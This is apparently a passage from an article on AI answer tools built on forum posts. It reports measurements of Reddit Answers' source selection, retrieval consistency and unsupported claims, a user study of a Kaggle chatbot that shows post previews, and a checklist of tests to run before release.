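The tool was more likely to use popular comments. The typical comment it selected outscored 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it passed over. Selected comments had also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post compared with 5.9 hours for the others. The tool's selections therefore have the same weaknesses as votes. If most of a forum's members wrongly believe that landlords have 60 days to return a deposit, the tool will probably repeat the mistake and add links that make it look well supported.

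Retrieval often returned posts from outside the community where the question came from. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only about one in six posts came from the original one. For questions from smaller communities, roughly two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones, so an Australian tenant could receive advice meant for Americans. Drawing on other communities can help when another forum has a better answer. But Goyal and colleagues found that, for 79% of the questions they checked, no retrieved post matched the question as closely as the post the question was based on. That comparison is a little unfair, because a question condensed from a post will resemble it.

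The tool also favored formal comments over personal ones, and its own answers were even less personal. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. A machine shouldn't write "my landlord", but if it turns one tenant's story into "landlords usually settle", readers can't tell that the claim rests on one case. It could instead write "one member in Ohio got the deposit back after filing". The pronoun counts don't measure how often Reddit Answers generalized from single cases like this.

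Links don't guarantee that the sources support the answer. Two automatic checkers assessed whether 2,000 claims in the tool's answers were supported. One judged 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, and both judged the same 8.7% unsupported. The true rate is uncertain but unlikely to be close to zero.

Asking the same question again could turn up different posts. Two runs used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% of the time for questions from small ones. When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost identical, so developers who want more consistent answers should work on the search first.

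### Showing who wrote the posts

Wang and colleagues built a chatbot that shows more of the community. It answers data science questions with material from Kaggle, a site where people share code and compete to solve problems. Below each answer, it displays previews of the posts it used, with their authors, votes, views and comments. Users can rank the posts by relevance or popularity.

In an experiment, 28 students worked on four tasks, each with a different kind of help. They rated the reliability of the information at 6.50 out of 7 for the chatbot with previews, 5.21 for the same chatbot without previews, 4.64 for GPT-4o, and 5.07 for browsing Kaggle without a chatbot. Students did significantly better on the tasks with the chatbot with previews than with GPT-4o or browsing. Its advantage over the version without previews could easily be chance.

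The previews made people trust the answers more, but it isn't clear that they helped people get more right. The added trust could be a problem if the chatbot is wrong. On the other hand, 22 of the students opened at least one original post, and ten said they did so to verify an answer. A future experiment could insert mistakes into some answers and test whether the previews help users notice them.

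Twelve of the students then compared four ways of showing sources. All twelve preferred previews to in-text citations. They also liked a summary of how many posts supported each solution, which would let a tenant see, for example, that ten members recommend small claims court and three recommend the housing office.

The students were also asked to think as authors, and all but one were willing to let the chatbot link to their posts. Some set conditions, such as showing the author's name or linking only to work they had already made open. Most expected the extra readers to encourage them to contribute more. These opinions came from people who had just used and liked the tool, and linking to someone's code is less sensitive than quoting a message from a support group. The opinions also don't show that authors would accept having a model trained on their posts, which usually brings them neither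 credit nor readers.

### Checks before release

Whichever design a developer chooses, a few checks can catch problems that a single quality score would miss:

- Test questions where the community's most common answer is wrong, and have an expert grade the replies.
- Give the model insults aimed at outsiders. Count how often it agrees, as well as how often it is rude.
- Describe the same conflict from both sides and see whether the model tells both people they are right.
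- Search its replies for invented experiences, private details and long passages copied from members.
- Compare it with the untuned model on ability and safety, in case training has damaged either.
- If it cites posts, have people trace a sample of claims to their sources, and repeat some questions to see whether the sources change.
- Report results separately for newcomers, experienced members and smaller groups, since an average can hide harm to any of them.
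- Ask members to review the replies, including some who rarely post, and give authors a way to withdraw their words.
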